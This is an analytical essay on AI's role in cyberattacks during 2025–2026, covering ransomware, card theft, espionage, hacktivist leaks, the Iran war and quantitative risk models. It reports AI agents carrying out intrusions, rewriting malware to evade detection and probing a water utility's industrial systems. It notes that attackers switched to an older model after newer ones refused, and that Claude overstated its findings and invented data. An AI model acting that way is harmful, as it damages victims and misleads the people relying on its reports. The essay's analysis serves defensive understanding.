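An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a group of schools in Britain in September 2026, and investigators had evidence only from the victims' side. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu argues that a person and an AI agent shared the work. Across nine retries, the attacker made the next attempt 40 to 101 seconds after a command failed. Once, the attacker changed a single detail after 49 seconds, then rewrote the whole command for a different tool 47 seconds later, which would normally take a person longer. New tasks began only after several minutes, as if a person were reading the results and deciding what to do next.

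The attacker also made mistakes typical of a language model, such as contacting the backup software through a different port from the one in its manual. The hardest part was linking the schools' separate networks so that an account from one would work on another. One wrong setting stops the link from working, and fixing it means reading the error and trying again.

Baciu is cautious about how much this proves. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer, so it can't name the model or rule out a person copying commands back and forth from a chatbot. An experienced intruder with a list of prepared alternatives might also retry quickly without AI. The summary of *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) uses a less cautious term for the attacks, "AI-automated".

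Security firms often present such cases as firsts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the security company Sysdig thought it had documented the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out by itself after the initial deployment. That attack, reported in July, began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. In the same month, Sophos (2026) announced that it had seen AI actively used as a "force multiplier" for the first time, almost a year after the GTG-2002 case. These claims indicate when each company first noticed a practice more reliably than when criminals started it.

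### A criminal zero-day

Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit probably built with the help of AI. Hughes and colleagues had seen nothing like it on the forums up to the end of 2025, so this looks like a real change.

It is less clear that many profit-driven attackers will follow. In Allodi and colleagues' model, mass attackers are slow to pay for new exploits, though AI could make them cheap enough to change that. But an extortionist who can get in by phoning an employee has little need for a zero-day. Anthropic says the attacks in its report used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and flaws the victims hadn't fixed.

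### Are smaller victims now worth attacking?

Anthropic claims that AI reduces the skill and labour a campaign takes but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from targets that used to be marginal and have reason to attack more of them with less attention to each. In the profit condition, c falls, R stays roughly the same, and victims with a small R become worth attacking.

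The campaign that Sela reconstructed from a criminal's server is the best test of the part about costs. From July 2026, a Chinese-speaking operator used three free, open-source programs that run AI agents to attack hundreds of online retailers. One program searched for flaws, one exploited them and one managed the campaign. The operator typed only a few short prompts per target, such as a request to read the report on a site's flaws and start. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and gained some degree of access to at least 27 companies, usually in less than a day. The operator stole at least 600,000 valid card records from two companies and put programs that steal customers' card details on the websites of five.

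The operator's own accounts show a mean cost of $25.46 per completed scan. If every attack cost that much and 27 of 105 succeeded, each break-in cost about $99 in computing, compared with an average of $439 for access bought from a broker. The following table compares the agents with a human expert. It uses the earlier estimate of $1,250 for 20 hours of the expert's work and assumes that both succeed equally often.

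| | AI agents | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $25 | $1,250 |
| Income needed from each break-in to cover costs | $99 | about $4,900 |
| The same, with $500 of expected punishment per attempt | about $2,000 | about $6,800 |

A shop whose data would bring in $3,000 is worth attacking with the agents but not with the expert. This supports the claim that marginal targets become worth attacking, though fear of prison now makes up most of the attacker's cost. The table also assumes that every break-in brings in money, but the known card thefts involved at most seven companies.

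The models in this campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, were not especially strong. On average, both had fallen well short of finishing AISI's easier simulated network. But AISI's agents had to break into one particular network, whereas a thief with hundreds of retailers to choose from can give up on the difficult ones. A model that usually fails can therefore still be profitable. The operator used Opus 4.6 because newer Claude models refused, so guardrails had some effect but did not stop the campaign.

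Sela warns that some of the evidence is the agents' own claims of success, and that the operator had deleted the records of 57 of the 105 attacks. Gambit checked many of the claims against stolen data and infected websites. In one case, the agents' clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which earned the operator nothing.

It is much harder to show that criminals now attack smaller victims because AI made them worthwhile. The retail campaign's targets included a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major US airline, both large enough to be worth attacking before AI. GTG-50020 wanted at least $1.5 million from one victim. The schools that 3AM attacked fit the claim better, but ransomware gangs were attacking schools years earlier. A proper test would compare the size of victims before and after criminals adopted agents, accounting for changes in which gangs were active.

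The assumption about payoffs is the weakest part of the claim. GTG-2002 used Claude to raise the payoff, R, by working out what each victim could afford and which threats would hurt most. Competition could lower R, since card details lose value when many people sell them. The flat ransom totals of 2024 and 2025 are consistent with an unchanged payoff, but most of the agent cases came later.

### Case reports and forum studies

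These cases seem to contradict the forum studies, which found few signs that AI had changed hacking. One reason is that most of the threads the researchers read closely date from before mid-December 2025. The GTG-2002 campaign falls in that period, but Aur0ra, the retail attacks and 3AM came later. In Hughes and colleagues' later data, forum members were using Claude heavily for ordinary software, and frkoo's card shop is a good example of this.

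The attackers in the case reports also differ from forum users, many of whom are beginners. Several of these attackers had broken into companies before or belonged to established groups. Sophos reports that private messages between affiliates of The Gentlemen, another ransomware group, suggest they used AI, particularly DeepSeek, though it is unclear how.

Rare offenders are also easy to miss. Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 offenders run campaigns like these and that each offender writes one thread. A researcher who read 3,000 threads at random would have about a 55% chance of finding none of the 20. An AI developer that searched for this behaviour could find most of them and publish the best ten. Both reports would be accurate, but their readers would get opposite ideas of what criminals do with AI.

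The cases weaken one of Hughes and colleagues' arguments. They expected that if AI could run the technical side of a criminal business, someone on the forums would be selling it. But the retail attacker's three programs were free, and Anthropic found criminals using PentAGI, which is also free to download. A tool can therefore be useful to criminals even if no one sells it. Forum members would probably still discuss free tools that worked, so their silence is some evidence that AI can't yet do this, but weaker evidence than it seemed.

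Sources disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", whereas Hughes and colleagues saw beginners fail to get anything useful out of AI. The case of the British ransomware seller supports Anthropic's claim, but most of the other criminals it describes seem to have been skilled already. AI developers also have to judge skill largely from prompts, so an experienced programmer who lets Claude write everything can look much like a novice.

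Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many accounts it bans for hacking each month, how many of their users reached a real victim, and how many had a record of earlier break-ins. Security firms could report how often they looked for traces of AI and found none.

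## Attacks driven by ideology, state aims or status

The criminals in those cases would eventually have stopped if nobody had paid them. Spies, saboteurs and hacktivists don't depend on payment, and some of them want damage that a thief would try to avoid. Cheaper attacks should help them too, since an attacker with a fixed budget could attack more often. But terrorist cyberattacks that kill people or cripple a country, which people have feared most from this group, have been extremely rare.

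### Why terrorists kept using bombs

How rare cyberterrorism is depends on the definition. A broad one includes hacktivists taking websites offline, which happens all the time, and the sabotage governments have carried out on each other's infrastructure. In the narrow sense, cyberterrorism is an attack through computers by a non-government group that tries to frighten a population by killing people or destroying something they depend on. Weimann (2004), in *Cyberterrorism*, noted that nobody had recorded a real case despite the gloomy predictions. He thought psychological, political and economic forces had combined to promote the fear.

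In April 2015, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on the broadcaster's social media pages. French investigators later linked the attack to hackers working for Russian military intelligence.

Giacomello (2004), in *Bangs for the Buck*, asked whether cyberterrorism would make sense for terrorists. He imagined a group comparing the costs and benefits of cyberattacks with those of its usual weapons. He concluded that the group should keep using bombs for the time being, and that the internet would be more useful to it for spreading its beliefs than for attacks.

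Some invented numbers show how large the gap could be. If a bombing works half the time and kills ten people when it does, each attempt kills five on average. If an attempt to sabotage a water plant by computer works one time in 20 and kills one person when it does, each attempt kills 0.05 on average. The sabotage would have to cost less than a hundredth as much as the bombing to kill more people for the same money. A bombing is also clearly an attack, whereas people might mistake a sabotaged pump for an ordinary fault. The main advantage of a cyberattack is that the attacker can stay far away, but that matters little to a group with plenty of suicide bombers.

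Nineteen years later, Giacomello's *More Bucks, Still No Bangs?* (2023) found that forecasts like his had largely held up. Terrorists had used the web and social media for fundraising, recruiting and above all propaganda, and had not wasted resources on ineffectual attacks on infrastructure. They could, however, use hacking to support physical violence. In 2015, the hacker Ardit Ferizi stole the details of about 1,300 US military and government staff and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of people for its supporters to kill.

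Cyberterrorism may have been rare because terrorists lacked the skill, did not want to attack this way, or had no cyberattack as effective as a bomb. Each explanation leads to a different forecast.

| What terrorists lacked | What AI should lead to |
|---|---|
| Skill | More cyberterrorism as soon as the tools work for beginners |
| Intent | Little change until some group takes up the idea |
| An effect to match a bomb's | More propaganda, but little more sabotage unless AI makes physical damage much more reliable |

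Weimann took the lack of skill seriously, and warned that the next generation of terrorists would grow up with hacking tools that were more powerful and easier to use. But a rich group could have hired hackers. Islamic State took in hundreds of millions of dollars a year at its height, while Conti's five teams cost about $146,000 a month, or less than $2 million a year. Criminals might have refused the work, since terrorism brings far more police attention than ransomware. Few of them would have known how to manipulate a power station's controllers, so a shortage of industrial skill may still have been part of the reason.

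Lack of intent is a weak explanation by itself. Islamic State plainly wanted to kill people but lacked interest in doing so by computer, which the effectiveness of bombs and guns would explain. Giacomello's argument therefore seems the strongest of the three, at least for groups that can get weapons and people to use them. It applies less well to a lone sympathiser on another continent, who may be choosing between a cyberattack and doing nothing. AI that supplied industrial skill could matter a good deal to that person.

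### What governments use cyberattacks for

Governments have had skill and money for years, so their record shows what attackers do when neither is scarce. The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010. It sped up and slowed down the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, but it didn't damage machinery there because it was built to act only on the exact equipment used at Natanz. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges, neither of which an AI model could have provided.

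Sabotage can also fail at the last step. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called TRISIS, intending to disable the functions that protect the plant. According to Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, a minor coding error made the attack fail. The safety system shut the plant down instead.

Some state attackers break into networks and then do nothing visible. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft and US agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the group was keeping this access so China could disrupt those services in a crisis or war. The group was hard to notice because it mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on the victims' computers. Such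 access earns no money and may never cause harm, so its danger can't be judged from loss figures or the number of past attacks.

North Korea uses cyberattacks to raise revenue. In May 2017, its hackers released WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led English hospitals and surgeries to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attackers collected roughly $140,000, or about 70 cents per computer. North Korea has since found much more lucrative methods. In February 2025, its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, after compromising a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff unknowingly approved the theft. The theft brought in nearly twice as much as all the ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

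The profit condition applies to these hackers much as it does to criminals, except that their own government won't punish them. They can also spend months on one target, because the state pays their wages whether or not an attack succeeds.

### Damage that nobody could profit from

Six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya. It reached its first victims through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies use. It then spread by itself between machines, partly with an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in Bitcoin, but the identification code it gave each victim was random, so even the attackers couldn't have used it to work out a decryption key.

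The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. Victims paid about $10,000 in ransom in the first days, roughly a millionth of the total damage. The damage estimate is rough, but even a tenth of it would exceed all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

Most of that damage would not have helped an extortionist. Victims stop paying once they learn that payment doesn't bring their files back, and each additional country affected may send its own police after the gang. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft, and LockBit's rules would have forbidden that. DarkSide had to close after its affiliate's attack shut a single pipeline for six days. Unlike a saboteur, a careful extortionist therefore has a financial reason to limit the damage.

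Russia probably didn't intend all of the damage NotPetya caused. Its target was Ukraine, but the worm spread further because nobody controlled it after its release. An AI model that helped someone write a similar worm would make such accidents more likely, though that person would still need a software flaw that let the worm into enough machines. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that NotPetya used, but many organisations had not installed it.

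### Cyberattacks in the 2026 Iran war

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent test of how governments and their supporters use cyberattacks when they have reason to cause harm. The American and Israeli side used hacking mainly to support bombing. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said that US Cyber Command was among the "first movers" in the initial strikes. The American Bazaar repeats a Financial Times report that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and, with the CIA, used them to target the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

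Iran's cyber response started slowly. In early March, Sophos saw a surge in hacktivist activity but no escalation in risk, and the head of the internet company Cloudflare said that Iranian operations had dropped dramatically, according to SecurityWeek. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* describes an attack on 11 March that wiped data from the systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company, and disrupted medical supply chains. A group called Handala claimed the attack as retaliation for suspected US strikes that killed Iranian schoolchildren. Fortune (2026) also reports that attackers hit an unnamed health care company with ransomware that US authorities have linked to Iran, but never asked for a ransom.

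Handala presents itself as a hacktivist group, but *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, from the Israeli think tank JISS, describes it as a persona linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Ababil of Minab seems to be another. Forensic evidence ties it to a group that works for the ministry, according to Security Affairs. It claimed destructive attacks in several countries, including a breach that Los Angeles's transit agency confirmed. The security company Hunt.io found a server that the attackers had left exposed on the internet, and described it in *Ababil of Minab Exposed*. The server held 2,238 files, including more than a gigabyte of data from the transit agency. If government employees run the most destructive "hacktivist" groups, counts of ideological attacks overstate what volunteers can do.

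#### From defaced screens to disabled alarms

The more worrying attacks were on programmable logic controllers, small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Iran's CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, had compromised at least 75 of them in a campaign that began in late 2023. OpenAI mentions a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, among the group's attacks from that period. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes wartime attacks that went further, disabling shutdown and alarm logic so that machinery could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. At one site the attackers kept the program that ran the equipment but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

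Attacks spread to more targets over the summer and autumn. In late July, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Investigators also suspect Iran of attacking freezers at US military shops, and in October hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. In December, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers that handle safety at American and British utilities.

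These attacks come closer to the cyberterrorism forecasts than anything in Weimann's time, though the attackers work for a state. The FBI and other agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, which is serious but much less destructive than a missile strike. An attacker who disables an alarm also has to wait for a fault or cause one, and operators may notice in time.

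#### What AI contributed

AI had a small, documented part in some of this activity. In the clearest case, Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script that listed and deleted databases, then attacked Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, in April. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) collects this and other examples. In several of them, analysts inferred AI use from features of the code, such as emojis that human malware writers rarely use. Check Point Research also thinks another Iranian group used AI to develop a wartime backdoor (malware that gives an intruder continuing access).

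The evidence is weaker for the attacks on industrial equipment. In August, the NSA (2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The warning didn't name the attackers, and the activity it described was reconnaissance and preparation. Sabin (2026) reports in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that CyberAv3ngers appear to have set up software for using several AI models at once, and that servers probably associated with the group were communicating with servers that host Claude. Recorded Future, which made both findings, has not established that AI played any role in the European refrigeration attacks.

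AI could clearly help with such attacks. Claroty, an industrial security company, had spent six months researching the brand of refrigeration equipment that the attackers hit, and then used AI to recreate that research in 28 minutes for about $6. At $10,000 a month, the top wage for Conti's coders, six months of work would have cost $60,000. Claroty already knew what a good answer looked like, which probably made the exercise easier, but industrial expertise is the one skill that rich terrorist groups would have found hard to hire.

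AI's effect is hard to separate from the war's because models improved greatly in the same months. CyberAv3ngers offer a partial test, because OpenAI caught the group using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment as early as October 2024, well over a year before the wartime escalation. An executive at Claroty told Sabin that geopolitical developments were increasing industrial hacking more than AI was. Both points suggest that intent explains what changed in 2026 better than skill does, although the models available in 2024 were much weaker.

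Recorded Future found that AI's clearest strategic effect was in propaganda. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted a stream of AI-generated memes and videos, and such accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. Giacomello's argument about terrorists would predict this if it were extended to governments.

### AI in espionage

Saturation is less likely to limit espionage than fraud. Spies don't have to sell what they steal, and two governments can read the same minister's email without making it less useful to either.

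In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the model did 80% to 90% of the operational work, including scanning networks, writing exploits and packaging stolen data. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* also notes that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

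A Russian operation used AI for a wider range of work in 2026. Anthropic calls it GTG-20006 and links it to a known espionage group, Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It reached some people indirectly by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests to pages that offered malware.

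This group's agents also checked whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. Each new detection used to give defenders some time, because the attackers had to pay programmers to rebuild their tools. If agents can do that in hours, a detection delays a spy only briefly. The same method would help a ransomware gang, but it is more useful to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for years.

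AI also did much of the work of extracting and sorting the hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. This may matter more than the break-ins. An intelligence service can usually steal more than its analysts can read, so espionage is plausibly limited by the number of people who can read and translate the material. AI therefore removes work for spies both before and after the theft, while a card thief still has to find a buyer and launder the money.

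#### Students with a stock of exploits

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha, is harder to classify. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public military and government material, and it scanned foreign government networks, which suggests it was working for the state or hoped to. But its members focused their hands-on work on victims in China. They may have been practising, building a reputation or doing paid work that Anthropic couldn't see.

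The group also had agents search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The mass attacker described by Allodi and colleagues would have little use for so many, because one working exploit per program is enough. A spy targeting particular ministries needs exploits that fit each ministry's equipment, and loses each one when the maker discovers and fixes the flaw. Making exploits easier to find should therefore change espionage sooner than ordinary crime.

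### One hacktivist and 42 targets

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, including at least four through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the exploit, which created an administrator account without needing a password. The hacktivist's AI agents copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns.

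The hacktivist then built a search tool called fafsearch and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data from these break-ins and older leaks, including health identity numbers and justice system records. Visitors to its dark web pages could search by name for people affiliated with the political movement the hacktivist opposed. The hacktivist built the tool alone, although matching names across so many badly formatted databases would once have taken a team.

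No one would have done this for money. The hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data and gave much of it away, because publication was the purpose. GTG-50020 wanted at least $1.5 million for a similar amount of data from one company. The harm continues after the attack, because anyone who wants to threaten a party member can now find that person's details for free. This makes harassment easier for people who couldn't have hacked anything.

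### The water utility in Monterrey

In all these cases the attacker chose the target, but in an attack in Mexico, AI seems to have suggested it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility, and steal data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude, while exploring the utility's office network, found a server linking that network to the industrial equipment. Nobody had told Claude about industrial systems, but it identified the server as important and looked for a way through it to the equipment.

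Claude found a login page protected by a single password. It read the manufacturer's documentation, made a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. Dragos concludes that AI gave this attacker no new industrial capability, but made the industrial equipment visible to someone already inside the office network.

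The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. A thief who stumbles on the controls of a city's water supply may ignore them, threaten to use them or sell the access to someone with worse intentions. An AI agent that reports everything valuable it finds will give more attackers that choice. Profit-driven attackers mostly have good reason to leave water systems alone, as DarkSide learned after attacking a pipeline. But not all of them are careful, and someone who buys the access may have motives other than profit.

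This is also a single, unusual case. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), which studies attacks on industry, called the use of AI at most stages of an attack "still extremely rare" in August 2026. Several victims in the same Mexican campaign were hacked manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Hacking for reputation

Lapsus$, a group made up largely of teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies in 2021 and 2022, mostly by tricking or bribing employees and taking over phone numbers. It tried to extort money, but it also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how well its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and it let its Telegram followers vote on whose data to leak next. The prospect of heavy punishment didn't stop one member, Arion Kurtaj, who was on bail in a hotel in 2022 when he hacked the maker of *Grand Theft Auto* and leaked clips of its unreleased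 game. An English court later ordered his indefinite detention in a secure hospital.

Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young English speakers, cares more about money. Its members talked their way past IT help desks to attack the casino companies MGM and Caesars in 2023, and Caesars reportedly paid about $15 million. But the online scene they come from also rewards boasting and humiliating one another, so an attack is worth something to them even if the victim refuses to pay.

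AI lets more status-seekers carry out impressive attacks, but an attack that a chatbot did may not impress anyone, as beginners on the crime forums found. Outsiders can't easily tell who did the work, though, so AI would still suit someone who wants to be in the news. A teenager who releases a worm to see how far it spreads, as several did before 2005, doesn't need a way to collect money. Such people are probably rare, and Windows is much harder to infect than it was then, but releasing a worm is one of the few ways a person with no backing could do damage on a very large scale.

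#### Harassment

Harassers fit the economic models worst, because a stalker or a former partner wants to hurt one person and doesn't need to make a profit. The main obstacles are time, effort and the risk of getting caught, and AI reduces the first two. In 2025, a Massachusetts man admitted to stalking a university professor for years. Among other things, he set up sexual chatbots that posed as her and gave strangers her home address. The chatbots could talk to any number of strangers at any hour without further work from him.

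The evidence that effort was what held people back is better for sexualised image abuse than for cyberterrorism. The abuse spread after Grok made such pictures easy to produce, which suggests that many people already wanted to make them but wouldn't pay a forum seller or learn to do it themselves. Figures for financial losses mostly leave out this harm because the victims don't lose money.

### Does only intent separate attackers now?

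Anthropic concludes from its cases that the main difference between state attackers and everyone else is "no longer sophistication but intent", because AI gives both the same capabilities. If so, the best way to predict attacks is to ask who wants to carry them out.

Anthropic's best evidence is the hacktivist, who worked alone with stolen AI keys and got into a third of 42 targets. The Chinese state group of 2025 got into a handful of about 30, or a sixth if a handful means five. The hacktivist had better models and probably easier targets, since a think tank's website is probably easier to break into than a technology company or a government agency. Still, a few years ago few people would have expected the two results to be close.

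All the attackers in Anthropic's report used Claude, so it isn't surprising that their methods looked alike. Some differences remained. GTG-20006 had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones and took over hotel networks to reach particular guests, while GTG-50029 mainly attacked websites. Company reports can't show what state attackers do without commercial AI, which may include their most skilled work.

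Another Anthropic analysis, of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, did find such differences. The highest-risk attackers behaved differently from the rest, for example by having AI run the whole chain of an attack and change course in real time. They were more sophisticated, even if their sophistication lay in using AI skilfully. A lack of technical skill is also still noticeable when attackers use AI. Recorded Future cites a security company's study of an attack on Iranian activists in January 2026, in which AI helped the attackers work quickly but "could not compensate" for their lack of technical understanding.

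States also have advantages that no AI model provides. They can protect their hackers from arrest, wait five years for a result, buy real equipment to practise on and employ people who can interpret stolen documents. A hacktivist with the same AI tools could match a state at stealing a political party's database, but probably not at building Stuxnet or maintaining access like Volt Typhoon's.

Anthropic also makes the narrower claim that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. The evidence supports this claim much better than the broader one, and researchers could test it. They could take 50 solved cases, half of them the work of states, remove the names, targets and motives, and ask experienced analysts to pick out the state attacks by technique alone. If the analysts did no better than chance, sophistication would no longer be a useful clue,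 at least for detected attacks.

Attackers' intent is also less fixed than the claim implies. The attacker in Monterrey took on a new target because Claude pointed it out, and CyberAv3ngers moved from defacing screens to disabling alarms after a war began. A forecast based on what attackers wanted the year before would have missed both changes.

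## Ranking the threats and choosing countermeasures

Governments and companies can't prepare equally for every attack, so they have to judge which ones AI is likely to make worse. The following table ranks the seven scenarios over the next year or two. The columns on motives and changes due to AI are based fairly directly on the evidence. The other three are judgements that a reasonable person could dispute.

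| Scenario | Main motive | Binding constraint (judgement) | What AI changes | Evidence on AI's effect (judgement) | Likely course (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Profit | People who can still be fooled, and ways to cash out | Cheap conversations in many languages, cloned voices and faces | Moderate | Already common; likely to grow while earnings per scammer fall |
| Extortion | Profit | Victims who pay | Faster work inside networks, quicker reading of stolen files | Moderate for speed, weak for income | Common, with more attempts on small organisations |
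| Mass exploitation of flaws | Profit or state aims | For thieves, turning break-ins into money; for spies, flaws that fit the target | Cheaper flaws and exploits | Strong for finding flaws, moderate for attacks | More common, probably among spies first |
| Espionage | State aims | Staff to read and translate stolen material | Faster break-ins, automatic sorting | Moderate, from a few detailed cases | More common, and mostly unseen |
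| Political leaks | Ideology or state aims | Committed people with enough time | One person can do a team's work | Weak, mainly one case | Occasional, but more frequent than before |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | State aims | Intent, then industrial knowledge | Quick research on unfamiliar equipment | Weak | Rare but severe; rises and falls with wars |
| Self-spreading destructive malware | State aims or status | A flaw that opens enough machines, and someone willing to lose control | Easier search for flaws, easier programming | Very weak | Rare, with the highest possible damage |

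The extortion row could go out of date fastest, because the number of victims who pay will matter less if criminals find more buyers for stolen data. The row on political leaks depends heavily on one French-speaking hacktivist, so two or three similar cases would be enough to call such leaks common. Nearly all the evidence on self-spreading malware predates AI agents.

### Models of expected loss

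Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to replace ratings like "weak" and "rare" with numbers. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, led the work, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. For each kind of attack, they estimate

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

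The analysis covers nine scenarios. Six concern criminals, from an amateur who alters invoices to a gang that locks a large company's files. Two concern sabotage of power utilities, and one concerns espionage against a defence contractor. None covers a political leak or self-spreading malware.

Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small companies shows how much guesswork this takes. They start with about 700 affiliates and assume that roughly 200 of them are skilled groups of about ten people. They then keep only the groups that attack companies of the right size, both lock and steal data, and break in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimate that each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The central estimates give a total of 2,000 attempts a year, but the total could be as low as 75 or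 as high as 20,000 using the ends of both ranges.

Each attempt must then succeed at nine steps, with estimated chances of success ranging from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the victim's files. Multiplying the nine central estimates gives about a 6% chance that the attack succeeds, or roughly 130 successful attacks a year. Murray and colleagues assume that about 30% of such victims pay, which would mean about 40 ransoms a year.

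All of these figures describe a world without useful AI. To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two tests of hacking skill: Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws that people had reported for a reward. Nine of 43 invited security experts estimated how each part of the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. The experts covered only this scenario because it required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was used to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

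With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and most for amateur phishing. No single part of the formula accounted for most of the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. As AI improved, more gangs attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. This fits the argument that AI makes marginal victims worth attacking, but it isn't independent evidence, since Claude could have learned that argument from its training text.

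Expected harm fell in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would slow down or mislead expert teams, but its ranges were also narrower than the original ones, which lowered the averages for a purely statistical reason. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help spies, and the espionage cases of 2025 and 2026 count against that conclusion.

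The estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. On the one scenario that both covered, the human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out new defences and guardrails, and they didn't model extreme losses separately, although they think rare catastrophes could account for much of the expected harm. They also calculated the harm if AI could solve every task in both tests, and it was far greater. By late 2026, with AI agents finding zero-days in widely used software, that calculation was probably closer to reality than the one for 2025.

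### Looking for the expensive steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the steps of an attack that take the most resources, rather than estimating how many attackers there are. Their theory is that AI does the most damage where it greatly reduces the resources needed for such a step. They drew on more than 12,000 cases in which attackers had tried to use AI and chose seven types of attack to study, including phishing, DDoS and zero-day attacks.

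Ten security experts at Google then estimated how many days of work it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total effort.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of effort |
|---|---|---|
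| Building or adapting the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |

These shares limit how much AI can save at any one step. If AI made the tools free and changed nothing else, an attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. A tenfold increase would require savings at several steps.

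Rodriguez and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges related to these steps. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%). They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and attack more targets, and didn't give them breakthrough abilities. That was reasonable for the model they tested, but results from late 2026 have made it outdated. Their finding that researchers had paid too little attention to evasion holds up better, since attackers' agents now rewrite malware until security products miss it.

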